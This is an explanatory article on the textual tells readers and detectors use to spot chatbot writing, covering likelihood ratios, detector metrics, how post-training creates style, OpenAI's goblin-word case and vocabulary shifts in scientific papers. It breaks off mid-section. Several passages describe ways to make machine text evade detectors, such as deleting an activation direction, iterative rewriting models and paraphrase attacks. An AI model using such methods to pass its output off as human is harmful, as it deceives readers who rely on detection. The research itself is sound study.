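# How optimization erases the tells people use to spot machine text

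## What a tell is and what it proves

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, people have put chatbot text into student essays, scientific papers, news sites and encyclopedia articles, often without disclosing it. A reader who wants to know whether a person wrote something usually has only the text to go on, and many readers have learned to look for habits such as the word "delve" or a dash where most people would put a comma.

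A tell is a feature that readers can notice and that is more common in machine text than in comparable human text. The human text has to be comparable because people's habits vary so much. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already*, Miranda (2026) describes learning to use the em dash from a well-known manual of nonfiction writing and repeatedly hearing that the result sounds like AI. Miranda argues that the em dash suggests AI only when it departs from the writer's usual habits.

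Tells also change. A habit can become less common or be replaced by a new one when developers retrain their models, users ask for a different style, or people run finished text through software that rewords it. A reader who still relies on the old habit may then accuse the wrong writer.

### Four kinds of tell

Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing is a long public catalogue of tells. Volunteer editors in WikiProject AI Cleanup maintain it to help find undisclosed chatbot text in the encyclopedia. Most entries include dated examples from real edits. The editors call the list descriptive and point out that many of the same features appear in human editorials, blogs and fan fiction. They also ask people not to treat the signs as the thing to fix, since that "could just make detection harder". At least one humanizing tool (a product or instruction file meant to make machine text read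 as human) now takes its instructions from the list.

The simplest tells are words and phrases. The editors sort the words chatbots favor by period: "delve", "tapestry" and "testament" belong to 2023 and early 2024, and "dependable", "quietly" and "steady" to the period since mid-2026. Each entry applies only to the exact word or phrase listed, since chatbots that overuse a word don't necessarily overuse its synonyms.

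A second kind of tell is in the structure of sentences and documents. Chatbots often use the pattern "it's not X, it's Y" and group things in threes. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) counted 7.13 groups of three per document in machine text, against 3.73 in documents by human experts. The statistician Alex Reinhart said in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that an earlier GPT model used present participles (the "-ing" form of a verb) about five times as often as people do. Older chatbots often ended Wikipedia articles with a section on "challenges" and a vaguely hopeful last sentence. Reinhart's team also found that models largely keep to one style while people adapt theirs to the situation, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, though a reader cannot see this difference in a single text.

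Other tells involve punctuation and formatting, such as bold type on every key phrase, lists in which each item opens with a bold label and a colon, and above all the em dash. McGill University cites a count by the independent researcher Freeburg in which GPT-4.1 used em dashes 3.28 times as often as human writers in standard essays. Curly quotation marks are also on Wikipedia's list, but they are weak evidence because Microsoft Word and Apple's devices put them into human text automatically, and because ChatGPT usually produces them but Claude usually does not.

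The last kind of tell is hedging and tone. In 2023 chatbots often added that something was "important to note". Once they could search the web, they began to write that details of a subject were "not widely documented", often because the search had failed. Since mid-2026 they have tended to tell the reader how to treat a claim, for example as tradition rather than archaeology. The Wikipedia editors consider this habit so rare in earlier output that finding it in an edit from before July 2026 makes a machine author much less likely. This kind also includes promotional tone, such as describing "vibrant" towns "nestled" in valleys.

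Some features are more common in human writing. *Saying More Than They Know* found 2.28 rhetorical questions per document in machine texts and 5.55 in texts by human experts. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, human editors more often write "there is a", "in order to", or "wrote" where a chatbot would use "authored". The page also lists perfect grammar and formal or "robotic" prose as indicators that do not work.

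### Where a machine gets its habits

Chatbots learn from human writing, yet they have habits that most humans lack. The explanation starts with how developers build them. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, only to predict how each passage continues. The result, called a base model, can only continue text, so if someone types in a question, it may well respond with five more questions, as though the first came from an exam paper.

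Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The model usually first learns to imitate example dialogues, and developers then optimize it for human or AI preferences, for instance by training it to prefer the better of two candidate answers (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Papers call the finished assistant post-trained, aligned or instruction-tuned. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after post-training and concludes that much of the recognizable style enters or grows stronger during this process. Further training can remove the style that earlier training added.

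### When a feature counts as evidence

Suppose a certain word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human texts and in 25 of every 1,000 machine texts. A machine text is then 25 times as likely as a human text to contain the word, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. To work out the probability that a machine wrote a particular text with the word in it, a reader also needs to know what share of all texts are machine texts. Say it is 20%.

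Of 10,000 texts, 2,000 are then machine-written and 8,000 human-written. The word appears in 50 of the machine texts and 8 of the human ones, so 50 of the 58 texts that contain it, or 86%, came from a machine. The general rule is to multiply the odds of a machine author before the reader sees the word by the likelihood ratio. Here those odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the ratio is 25, so the new odds are 6.25 to 1, which is a probability of 86%.

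The table shows what happens to the same pile of texts when the developer retrains the model to use the word less. It also includes a case in which the machine rate stays the same and human writers start using the word more.

| Situation | Human texts with the word (of 8,000) | Machine texts with the word (of 2,000) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a machine author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 | 50 | 25 | 86% |
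| Machine rate falls to 2 per 1,000 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| Machine rate falls to 0.5 per 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Machine rate stays at 25, human rate rises to 5 per 1,000 | 40 | 50 | 5 | 56% |

In the third row, the word has become a sign of a human author. Seeing it should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that a text is machine-written from 20% to 11%. A reader who learned the word from the original model and still treats it as proof of machine writing will misjudge eight out of nine texts that contain it.

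The em dash has lost some of its value as a tell. An earlier version of Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, quoted by FlowingData, described it as a current sign of machine text. The page now lists it under historical indicators, with an end date of September 2026. In between, The Economist compared its own articles with chatbot versions of them. In the passages that Gruber (2026) reproduces, ChatGPT uses markedly fewer em dashes than any other writer in the study, humans included, and only Claude uses more than the humans do. The likelihood ratio of an em dash therefore now depends on which chatbot and version the suspected writer would have used, since many people still run older models.

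The background rate also changes. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* reports that em dashes in a sample of 490,000 English-language web pages rose from 5.79 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 11.19 at the start of 2026, while a set of words typical of AI rose from 11.94 to 26.02. The sample mixes human and machine authors, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from people adopting these habits. The fourth row of the table applies to any part that does.

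The starting share of machine texts matters just as much as the ratio. If only 2% of the texts are machine-written, finding the original word, with its ratio of 25, raises the probability that a text is machine-written to 34%, so people wrote most of the texts that contain it. Language models that judge authorship also account for the starting share badly. When Laubrock told them the share of machine texts, base models adjusted their judgments too little and most post-trained models adjusted too much.

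The absence of a tell doesn't show that a person wrote the text, either. In the example, 975 of every 1,000 machine texts lack the word, and not finding it lowers the probability that a machine wrote the text only from 20% to 19.6%.

Two words with a ratio of 25 each give a combined ratio of 625 only if they occur independently within human text and within machine text, which they seldom do. The Wikipedia editors observe that favored words cluster in chatbot output, which makes a cluster stronger evidence than multiplying the ratios suggests. Clustering in human writing makes it weaker evidence. A person who writes tourist brochures may well use both "nestled" and "vibrant", so the pair proves very little when the comparison is with that writer's other work.

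### What a reader can name and what software can measure

A tell is a difference that a reader can point to and argue about. Software can also use differences that nobody would notice, such as small shifts in the frequency of hundreds of ordinary words. Laubrock found that simple classifiers using counts of words and short word sequences separated human from machine-written German texts well. Language models asked directly to tell them apart did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Human readers wrongly take first-person pronouns or references to personal experience as signs of a human author, though the inference sounds reasonable.

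Laubrock borrows a distinction from psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model" of judgment between a cue's validity, which is how well it tracks the truth, and its utilization, which is how much a judge relies on it. Retraining a model can quickly destroy a tell's validity, while readers go on relying on it for years.

A detector is software that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written from the text alone, without a secret key. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main types. Statistical detectors, such as DetectGPT and Binoculars, need no labeled examples. They test, for instance, whether the wording is unusually predictable to a language model. Trained detectors, including the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers that have learned from large collections of human and machine text. Both types, like human readers,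 rely on a difference in rates, which a change in the model can shrink. Anand and colleagues therefore treat detector scores as a measure of how far two styles differ, not as proof of authorship.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags as machine-written. This is easy to confuse with the share of flagged texts that people wrote. A detector that flags every text containing the word from the example has a false positive rate of 0.1%, yet people wrote 8 of the 58 texts it flags, or 14%.

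The other number is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If three human texts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and three machine texts score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the machine text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A tell can be strong evidence where it appears and still be nearly useless for separating machine texts from human ones, because it may rarely appear. The one-word detector has an AUROC of only 0.512 (counting ties as half) because the word is absent from the great majority of texts.

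The AUROC measures how well a detector ranks texts, but it doesn't set the cutoff between "human" and "machine". In a pilot study by Laubrock, four commercial models judged German group-chat messages. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings reached an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90, but none of the four models labeled more than 16% of the machine-written messages as AI under any version of the instructions. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34. A value below 0.5 means that it tended to rate human messages as more machine-like than the machine-written ones.

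### Where optimization acts

Optimization here means any process that pushes text toward a goal, whether or not that goal involves detection. It can happen at four points between the developer and the reader.

The first is the developer's own training. A company may try to remove a habit because customers complain about it, as OpenAI did with em dashes in GPT-5.1, or a habit may change as a side effect of training for something else. Either kind of change reaches everyone who uses the new model.

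Users can ask a chatbot to stop using em dashes, but according to McGill University, Freeburg found that this had almost no effect with some models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) proposes that the dashes persist because chatbots learn to write in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type. In its explanation, when a user forbids that formatting, chatbots still tend to divide up the text, and use dashes to do it.

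A third place is later fine-tuning, in which someone trains an existing model further on a narrower set of texts or toward a narrower goal. Xu and colleagues report that more training on ordinary text is enough to make a model's output score as human again, even when nobody is trying to evade a detector.

Finally, people can rewrite the finished text by hand, with a humanizing tool, or by having another model paraphrase it. Researchers call this a paraphrase attack when it is meant to keep, or does keep, a detector or reader from recognizing the text. Ordinary editing changes some tells and misses others. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited machine drafts to match their personal style. The edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts, and participants removed 23% of the 254 em dashes, perhaps because that tell is well known. They removed "exploring",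 "guiding" and "understanding" only twice each, although each word appeared about 15 to 30 times in the editable drafts and almost never in the human comparison texts.

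## Models compared before and after post-training

A chatbot's writing habits could come from the human text it first learned from, its post-training, or the procedure that picks each next word. To tell these apart, researchers compare the chatbot with the base model it was built from. The two share an architecture and a first round of training, so if only the chatbot writes in a recognizable style, post-training is the likely cause. Companies that sell chatbots mostly keep their base models private, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

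### One opening, three continuations

Anand and colleagues collected the openings of 500 human texts, 100 each from scientific abstracts, short stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles, nearly all written before ChatGPT. Each opening was 75 to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. They compared the human author's continuation with one by a base model and one by the assistant made from that model. They kept a machine continuation only if its length was within 20% of the human one, and discarded base-model texts that had broken down.

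Their first measure uses no detector. They built a searchable index of about 600 billion tokens of text, almost all from before 2023, and looked up how much of each continuation already existed there word for word. For every word in a text, they found the longest run of words that starts at that point and appears somewhere in the index. The average length of these runs is the overlap density:

ρ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

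Here N is the number of words in the text and ℓᵢ is the length of the longest matching run that starts at word i. If a four-word text has runs of 3, 2, 2 and 1 words, its overlap density is 8/4, or 2. A high value means the text stays close to wording people have used before.

| Kind of text | Human | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
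| Short stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

The order is the same in every row. The human figures are probably too high, because the index includes some of the collections that supplied the human texts, such as the essay site IvyPanda. The gap between the two machine columns is more informative, though a base model that reproduces a memorized news story would also score well. No reader could notice a difference in overlap density, however.

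Detectors separated the two kinds of machine text much more sharply. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base-model ones, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Only Fast-DetectGPT did not follow this pattern, and it also had a higher false positive rate on the human texts.

Part of this gap comes from the way Anand and colleagues prompted the models. Base models received the bare opening, while assistants received a chat instruction to write, for example, a news article beginning with the same words. When three assistants were given the bare opening too, their detection rates were still higher than the base models', by 89.9 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B, 50.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and 30.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. For the Qwen model, the prompt may matter as much as the training.

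Xu and colleagues reached the same result with a simpler design. They gave each model the first sentence of a passage and had the detectors score what it wrote next. When the first sentence was human, Pangram rated the Llama-3-8B base model's continuations 98.8% likely to be human on average, and the post-trained version's 17.1%. GPTZero's averages were 96.7% and 30.3%. The gap was similar for Qwen3-8B, and for both models when a machine wrote the first sentence. Building on this finding, the team lightly trained a model to turn machine paraphrases back into their human originals, then rewrote texts by passing them through it several times.

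Studies that count grammatical features are consistent with the detector results. According to *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), post-trained models use nominalizations (nouns made from verbs, such as "consumption") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate, and GPT-4o uses passives without a named agent about half as often as people do. Llama base models are closer to the human rates for both. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared models with human English on six dimensions of style and found that the Llama 3.1 base model was closest overall.

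### Removing one direction inside the model

As a model writes, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and updates the list layer by layer. Each list can be treated as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Anand and colleagues calculated the average position for an assistant and for its base model, then found the direction from one average to the other. They had the assistant write again while they removed the part of each list that lay along that direction, much as one could remove the east-west part of a journey and keep the north-south part. They did not change the model's parameters.

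The team needed only 25 openings to find the direction for each model. Each layer yields a different candidate direction, and they chose the one that lowered Pangram's detection rate most. On 500 other openings, the rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for seven of the 11 models, based on the paper's model-by-model figures (its text gives the number as eight). For Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 100% to 2%.

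As a control, the researchers deleted random directions in four of the models. The best of five random directions lowered Pangram's rate by at most 1.6 points, while the direction they had calculated lowered it by 69.8 to 99.2 points. This rules out the idea that any small disturbance makes a model's text pass as human. But the control is lenient, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions carries very little of what the model is doing, so deleting it changes almost nothing. A stricter control would delete other directions that carry a lot of what the model is doing.

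The deletion also worked better against Pangram, the detector that had guided the choice of layer, than against other detectors. In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-7B, Pangram flagged 13.6% of the altered model's texts, while an open-source detector called ImBD still flagged 85.6%, so the direction doesn't contain all of the machine style.

The method worked less well on four models. The rate fell by 36.4 points for Mistral-7B and 9.8 for the smallest Qwen model. It fell by only 6.0 and 5.8 points for Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, two assistants from the Allen Institute for AI. The Tulu result is the most useful because Tulu-3-8B starts from the same base model as Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose rate fell by 73.2 points. The difference must therefore come from how the two organizations post-trained the base model.

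The Allen Institute publishes its models at several stages of post-training, so Anand and colleagues could repeat the test at each one. When Tulu had only been trained to imitate example answers, deleting the direction lowered the share of text Pangram flagged by 51 points for essays and 56 for stories. After the next stage, preference training, deleting it had no effect on either. The researchers conclude that the imitation stage adds the most stable part of the style. But Pangram flagged 99% of the finished model's output, so the style was still there. The later training may have spread it over many directions, in which case deleting one would no longer lower the rate.

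### What human ratings contribute

A popular explanation for why chatbots overuse words like "delve" is that the people who rate their answers like these words. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward of Florida State University have tested this twice. In the earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they chose 21 words that had spread rapidly in biomedical abstracts and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. They found these words far less often in the kinds of text used for training, including news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts, than in ChatGPT's output. They also could not confirm the theory that "delve" came from Nigerian English or another variety that raters may speak.

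They also compared how predictable human and ChatGPT abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2, using a score that is lower for more predictable text. With the base version, human and ChatGPT abstracts scored almost the same, at 1.616 and 1.633. With the post-trained version, they scored 1.051 and 0.886, so ChatGPT's prose was more predictable than human prose. Post-training had apparently moved Llama 2 toward a style it shares with ChatGPT, another company's model.

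Their experiment with readers was inconclusive. The 201 participants, all from India, showed no significant overall preference for abstracts with or without the favored words. They tended to reject abstracts that had "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they had learned to distrust the word by 2024.

In the follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2-3B continue 9,853 abstracts from 2020. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words, and "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4, an increase of 8,342%. The exact percentage for "nuanced" is unreliable because 0.6 per million in a collection of 2.3 million words is only one or two occurrences. The overall direction is still hard to doubt, because the post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version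 did, and all but one of them more often than the human authors did.

Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between two abstracts of similar length, one of which contained more of these words. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favored the abstract with more of the words. The difference is statistically significant but small. They argue that training can turn slight preferences into strong habits.

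The standard mathematics of preference training partly supports them. The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is modeled as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in reward between the two. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to a d of about 0.096. Training that maximizes the reward, but penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, ideally multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is 2.6, and further rounds of training can increase it. So a preference that a rater would hardly notice could more than double how often a model writes one kind of answer.

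It could not easily make a single word eighty times as common, especially since the abstracts in each pair differed by several words. Raters also chose the wordier abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". The experiment can't explain "delve" either, because Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract that contained it or any of the other 20 words from their first study.

Some of the excess may come from the example answers that models imitate earlier in post-training. Juzek and Ward set this possibility aside, saying that nobody had linked such training to overused words, but the Tulu results are a reason to reconsider it. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source of the "not X but Y" pattern. It cites the first "delve" study as evidence but acknowledges that the study left the question open.

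### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

The best-documented case of a single habit comes from OpenAI, which could inspect its own rewards and training data. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar. OpenAI started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include it. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was alarmed at the time.

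A larger rise came with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff noticed that it was concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. That personality, "Nerdy", instructed the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". An average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as an average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

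The instruction alone could not explain why the habit grew from one model to the next, so the staff examined the training. During reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers to a task, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The company compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited.

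This reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instruction. Yet as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instruction. OpenAI describes a loop that could spread such a habit further. The reward favors playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model uses the word more often. The developer then includes some of these answers in the examples for later training, which makes the word even more likely to appear. When OpenAI staff searched the example data for GPT-5.5, they found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

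The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option but still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so the company added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and it does not report training a second model without the reward to see whether the goblins would disappear. But the skewed reward, the parallel rise outside the Nerdy setting and the goblins in the reused data fit together well. They also show that a habit can outlast the reward that started it once it has entered the training data.

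### Does a late origin make tells easy to remove?

Some researchers doubt that tells begin in post-training. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared how often 24 features appeared in the output of 13 models and in large samples of human text. The Llama-3.1-8B base model used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human sample. Across four pairs of base and post-trained models, no difference in average overuse was statistically significant.

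This test had little chance of finding a difference. In three of the four pairs the average rose after post-training, by between 138% and 1,194%, and a single feature can dominate the average. Headings account for more than 80% of the figure for the post-trained version of OLMo-1B. Still, a base model that writes "delve into" so often needs an explanation. Mahapatra suggests that prompts for explanations draw out formal, expository prose, which is only a fraction of the text a model learned from. The training data may also have included chatbot text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* describes OpenAI's old base model davinci-002 as the last in its comparison that was not trained on the output of earlier models. If so, newer base models learn partly from text shaped by earlier models' post-training, and they are no longer a clean sample of human style.

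Base models are also poor assistants. Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare pairs of continuations, and it rated those from post-trained models more fluent than those from base models 94.4% of the time and more relevant 97.4% of the time. With the direction deleted, the post-trained models still beat the base models on relevance 95.4% of the time, but on fluency only 66.3% of the time. On a five-point scale, they scored about three-quarters of a point below the unaltered post-trained models on both measures.

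Claude is a post-trained model and may favor the style of other post-trained models. A human rater, who was one of the paper's authors, scored 60 pairs without knowing which model had written which text, and found a loss of half a point in fluency and none in relevance. However, the worst examples show a clear drop in quality. In an essay on Chinese values, the altered Llama model wrote "the way we get these things, that's change". Deleting more than the full component lowered detection further but damaged the writing more. Xu and colleagues similarly made assistants look more human with ordinary web text, but those assistants could not paraphrase usefully. Training a model directly against a detector is an attempt to lower detection without making the model worse.

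Detector results are also hard to interpret. If most of a trained detector's machine examples came from chatbots, it may pass base-model text simply because it never learned to recognize it. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says in The Decoder's *Pangram CEO says language models give themselves away* that the company has little insight into why its classifier labels text as it does. Counts of words and grammatical features don't depend on detectors, and they also indicate that much of the change happens in post-training, so the evidence for that origin is fairly solid. The evidence on removing tells is thinner. Anand and colleagues read samples of the altered text and found it plainer, with less rhetoric and formatting, but they did not count individual tells before and after.

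All of these before-and-after comparisons use open models, and the largest one in the deletion test has 32 billion parameters. In the one trial on a commercial model, Xu and colleagues applied their rewriting method to GPT-4.1-nano through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The rewritten texts kept their meaning, but the detectors still classified them as machine-written. Xu and colleagues suspect that the service mixes in its own post-training, but outsiders cannot check this. A developer does not face this obstacle, and commercial models do lose and gain individual habits between versions.

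Xu and colleagues do not settle whether post-training must leave detectable marks or whether better methods could avoid them. None of the recipes in the deletion test avoided them. Before the researchers altered anything, Pangram flagged at least 95.6% of the output of each of the 11 assistants.

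## Word counts in published papers since 2022

Researchers count words in scientific papers to measure how common a writing habit becomes once millions of people use chatbots. Experiments on open models can trace a habit to its source, but they don't show how far it spreads. PubMed, a biomedical database, and arXiv, a site where scientists post papers, often before journal publication, both hold large numbers of dated abstracts from before and after ChatGPT. Nobody knows which of the later abstracts a chatbot helped to write, so the studies estimate the share of a whole collection that had such help and cannot judge a single paper.

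### Counting excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) uses 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024 to compare how often words appeared with how often earlier years would have predicted. The method comes from studies of excess mortality, which made the same comparison for deaths during the Covid pandemic.

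For each word, they took the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022 and extended the trend by two years. The expected share for 2024 is

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

The formula for a word's expected share of abstracts, q, leaves out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected that year's papers. If a word was becoming rarer, the formula holds it at its 2022 level, which keeps the estimated excess low. Dividing the observed share p by the expected share gives a ratio, r = p/q, that highlights rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. Common words such as "potential" stand out more in the gap, δ = p − q, which was 5.2 percentage points for that word. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so this gap amounts to roughly 78,000 extra abstracts.

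Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, report that "crucial" appeared in 3.3% of abstracts from the publisher MDPI in 2021, 3.5% in 2022 and 9.9% in 2024. If the share had kept rising by 0.2 points a year, it would have reached 3.9% in 2024, so the gap is 6.0 points and the ratio of actual to expected share is about 2.5. In PubMed, the gap for the same word was 3.7 points.

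A gap of 6 points suggests that chatbots processed at least 6% of the abstracts. To see why it is a minimum, suppose that they processed a share m, that a share a of those abstracts contain the word, and that all other abstracts contain it at the expected rate q. Then

p = m × a + (1 − m) × q, and so δ = m × (a − q)

Because a − q is at most 1, m is at least δ. It is usually much larger, since chatbots rewrite many abstracts without adding any given word.

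Counting abstracts that contain at least one word from a group raises the minimum estimate of chatbot use. Kobak and colleagues found a gap of 13.6 percentage points for a group of 291 rare words and 13.4 for a separate group of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "insights". They averaged the two to get their main result, that chatbots processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. For comparison, a group of four Covid words had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

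The minimum was about 5% for Britain and Australia, about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computing papers from China. These differences may reflect how people edit chatbot text more than how many people use chatbots. Kobak and colleagues note that native speakers may be better at noticing unnatural words and deleting them.

"At least" also depends on the projection being right. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (Lee, 2026) applied a version of the method to years before ChatGPT, when the true share was zero, and still found gaps of up to 2.2 percentage points for single words and 2.9 for groups. Picking the words that give the largest gap, as Kobak and colleagues did, can inflate the result further. Lee avoided this by choosing the words in one half of the journals and measuring them in the other. Errors of this size would not account for a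 gap of 13.5%, but they could account for much of a small one.

### Some markers fall while others keep rising

Words that are unusually common in chatbot-assisted papers are called markers. Several research papers published in March and April 2024 listed them. One, on peer reviews, named "commendable", "meticulous" and "intricate". Another, on scientific papers, named "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing".

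Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in nearly 1.3 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. The words on those two lists began to fall in April 2024. "Significant" and "additionally", which Geng and Trotta had linked to ChatGPT in their own paper that spring, kept rising. That paper had 11 citations when they checked, against 87 and 58 for the papers behind the two lists. They conclude that authors had learned to avoid the notorious words but not the ordinary ones.

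The MDPI study continues through 2025 and covers the full text of 1.25 million articles. The table shows the share of articles that contain each word at least once.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| crucial | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| underscores | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |

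Of the 80 terms that Thelwall and Kousha tracked, 30 became less common in full articles in 2025, compared with four in 2024. Use of "delve" fell by more than half in a year, while "enhance" spread to almost two-thirds of all articles. "Crucial" leveled off in full articles but fell from 9.9% to 7.9% in abstracts.

Counting the articles that contain a word misses how often each article repeats it. In biomedical papers that use "underscore" at least once, the typical number of uses rose from 1.22 in 2022 to 1.76 in 2025, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025).

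A list of suspected words can also miss markers that nobody thought of. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, started from the 20,000 most common English words, merged their inflected forms into 14,484 entries, and tested each for a change of trend after 2022 in 2.5 million full papers. They found 796 words that surged, 199 that declined, and only 71 that rose and then dropped, including "delve", "realm" and "intricate". The declining words are plain ones such as "good", "show" and "happen". Vocabulary changed most in computer science and hardly at all in mathematics.

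By 2025, about eleven words were still well above their old trend for every one that had risen and then dropped. The number that dropped, 71, could easily grow, because the data contain only three yearly points after 2022 and a word had to peak by 2024 to show a drop. The affected words are a small part of scientific vocabulary. Bekkerman and colleagues measured how varied the words were within each stretch of 50 and found no statistically significant change of trend in any of the five disciplines.

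### Matching the words to particular models

Geng, Dong and Poibeau compared the words in new arXiv papers with the words particular models tend to use in *Beyond Via* (2026). They had models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek rewrite 2,000 abstracts from January to October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. "Delve" and "intricate" had largely disappeared from the newer models' writing. Some of these models, including DeepSeek's and GPT-5 nano, often put "via" and "beyond" in titles. In the titles of real papers, both words rose clearly above their earlier trend only from 2025.

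The frequency of other words changed direction. "Together" became much rarer in real abstracts and then quickly recovered. The researchers attribute this to older models using it rarely and newer ones using it often. "Furthermore" rose sharply and then returned almost to its earlier trend. Every model they tested except GPT-5 nano overused it.

They also used these differences to estimate how much text came from each model. Suppose a model uses a word three times as often as human authors and writes 10% of all abstracts. The word's overall frequency should be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3, or 1.2 times its frequency in human writing. Many mixtures of models could produce the same frequency for one word, so Geng and colleagues looked for the mixture that best fitted 2,741 words at once. The share of text resembling GPT-3.5 rose and then fell. The estimated shares are rough because the models write alike.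 Software trained to tell four of them apart was right only about 60% of the time. The calculation also assumes that scientists give chatbots instructions like those in the experiment.

### A model of writers who respond to detection

*LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) examines how writers should behave if readers or software penalize text that looks machine-written. It describes each text by several numbers. One measures the attribute that attracts suspicion, such as the frequency of "delve", and the others measure everything else that affects quality. The penalty applies when the first number exceeds a threshold.

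Every writer makes two choices: what fraction of the work to give the chatbot, and how much of the suspicious attribute to edit out afterwards. The writer tries to maximize

quality of the text − penalty if flagged − cost of the writer's own work − cost of editing

The chatbot's draft always has more of the suspicious trait than the writer's own. Editing always takes more effort than the improvement in quality is worth, so nobody bothers to edit when there is no detection.

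Suppose, using invented numbers, that each tell lowers quality by 1 point, the writer's own draft has 2 tells, and the chatbot's has 4. The chatbot's draft also has better arguments and saves time, and writers differ in how much they value these advantages. Removing all the tells lowers the score by 3 points for the effort of reading through the draft, plus half a point per tell. When detection is in use, the penalty for leaving in any tell is so large that everyone edits. The table gives each option's total score.

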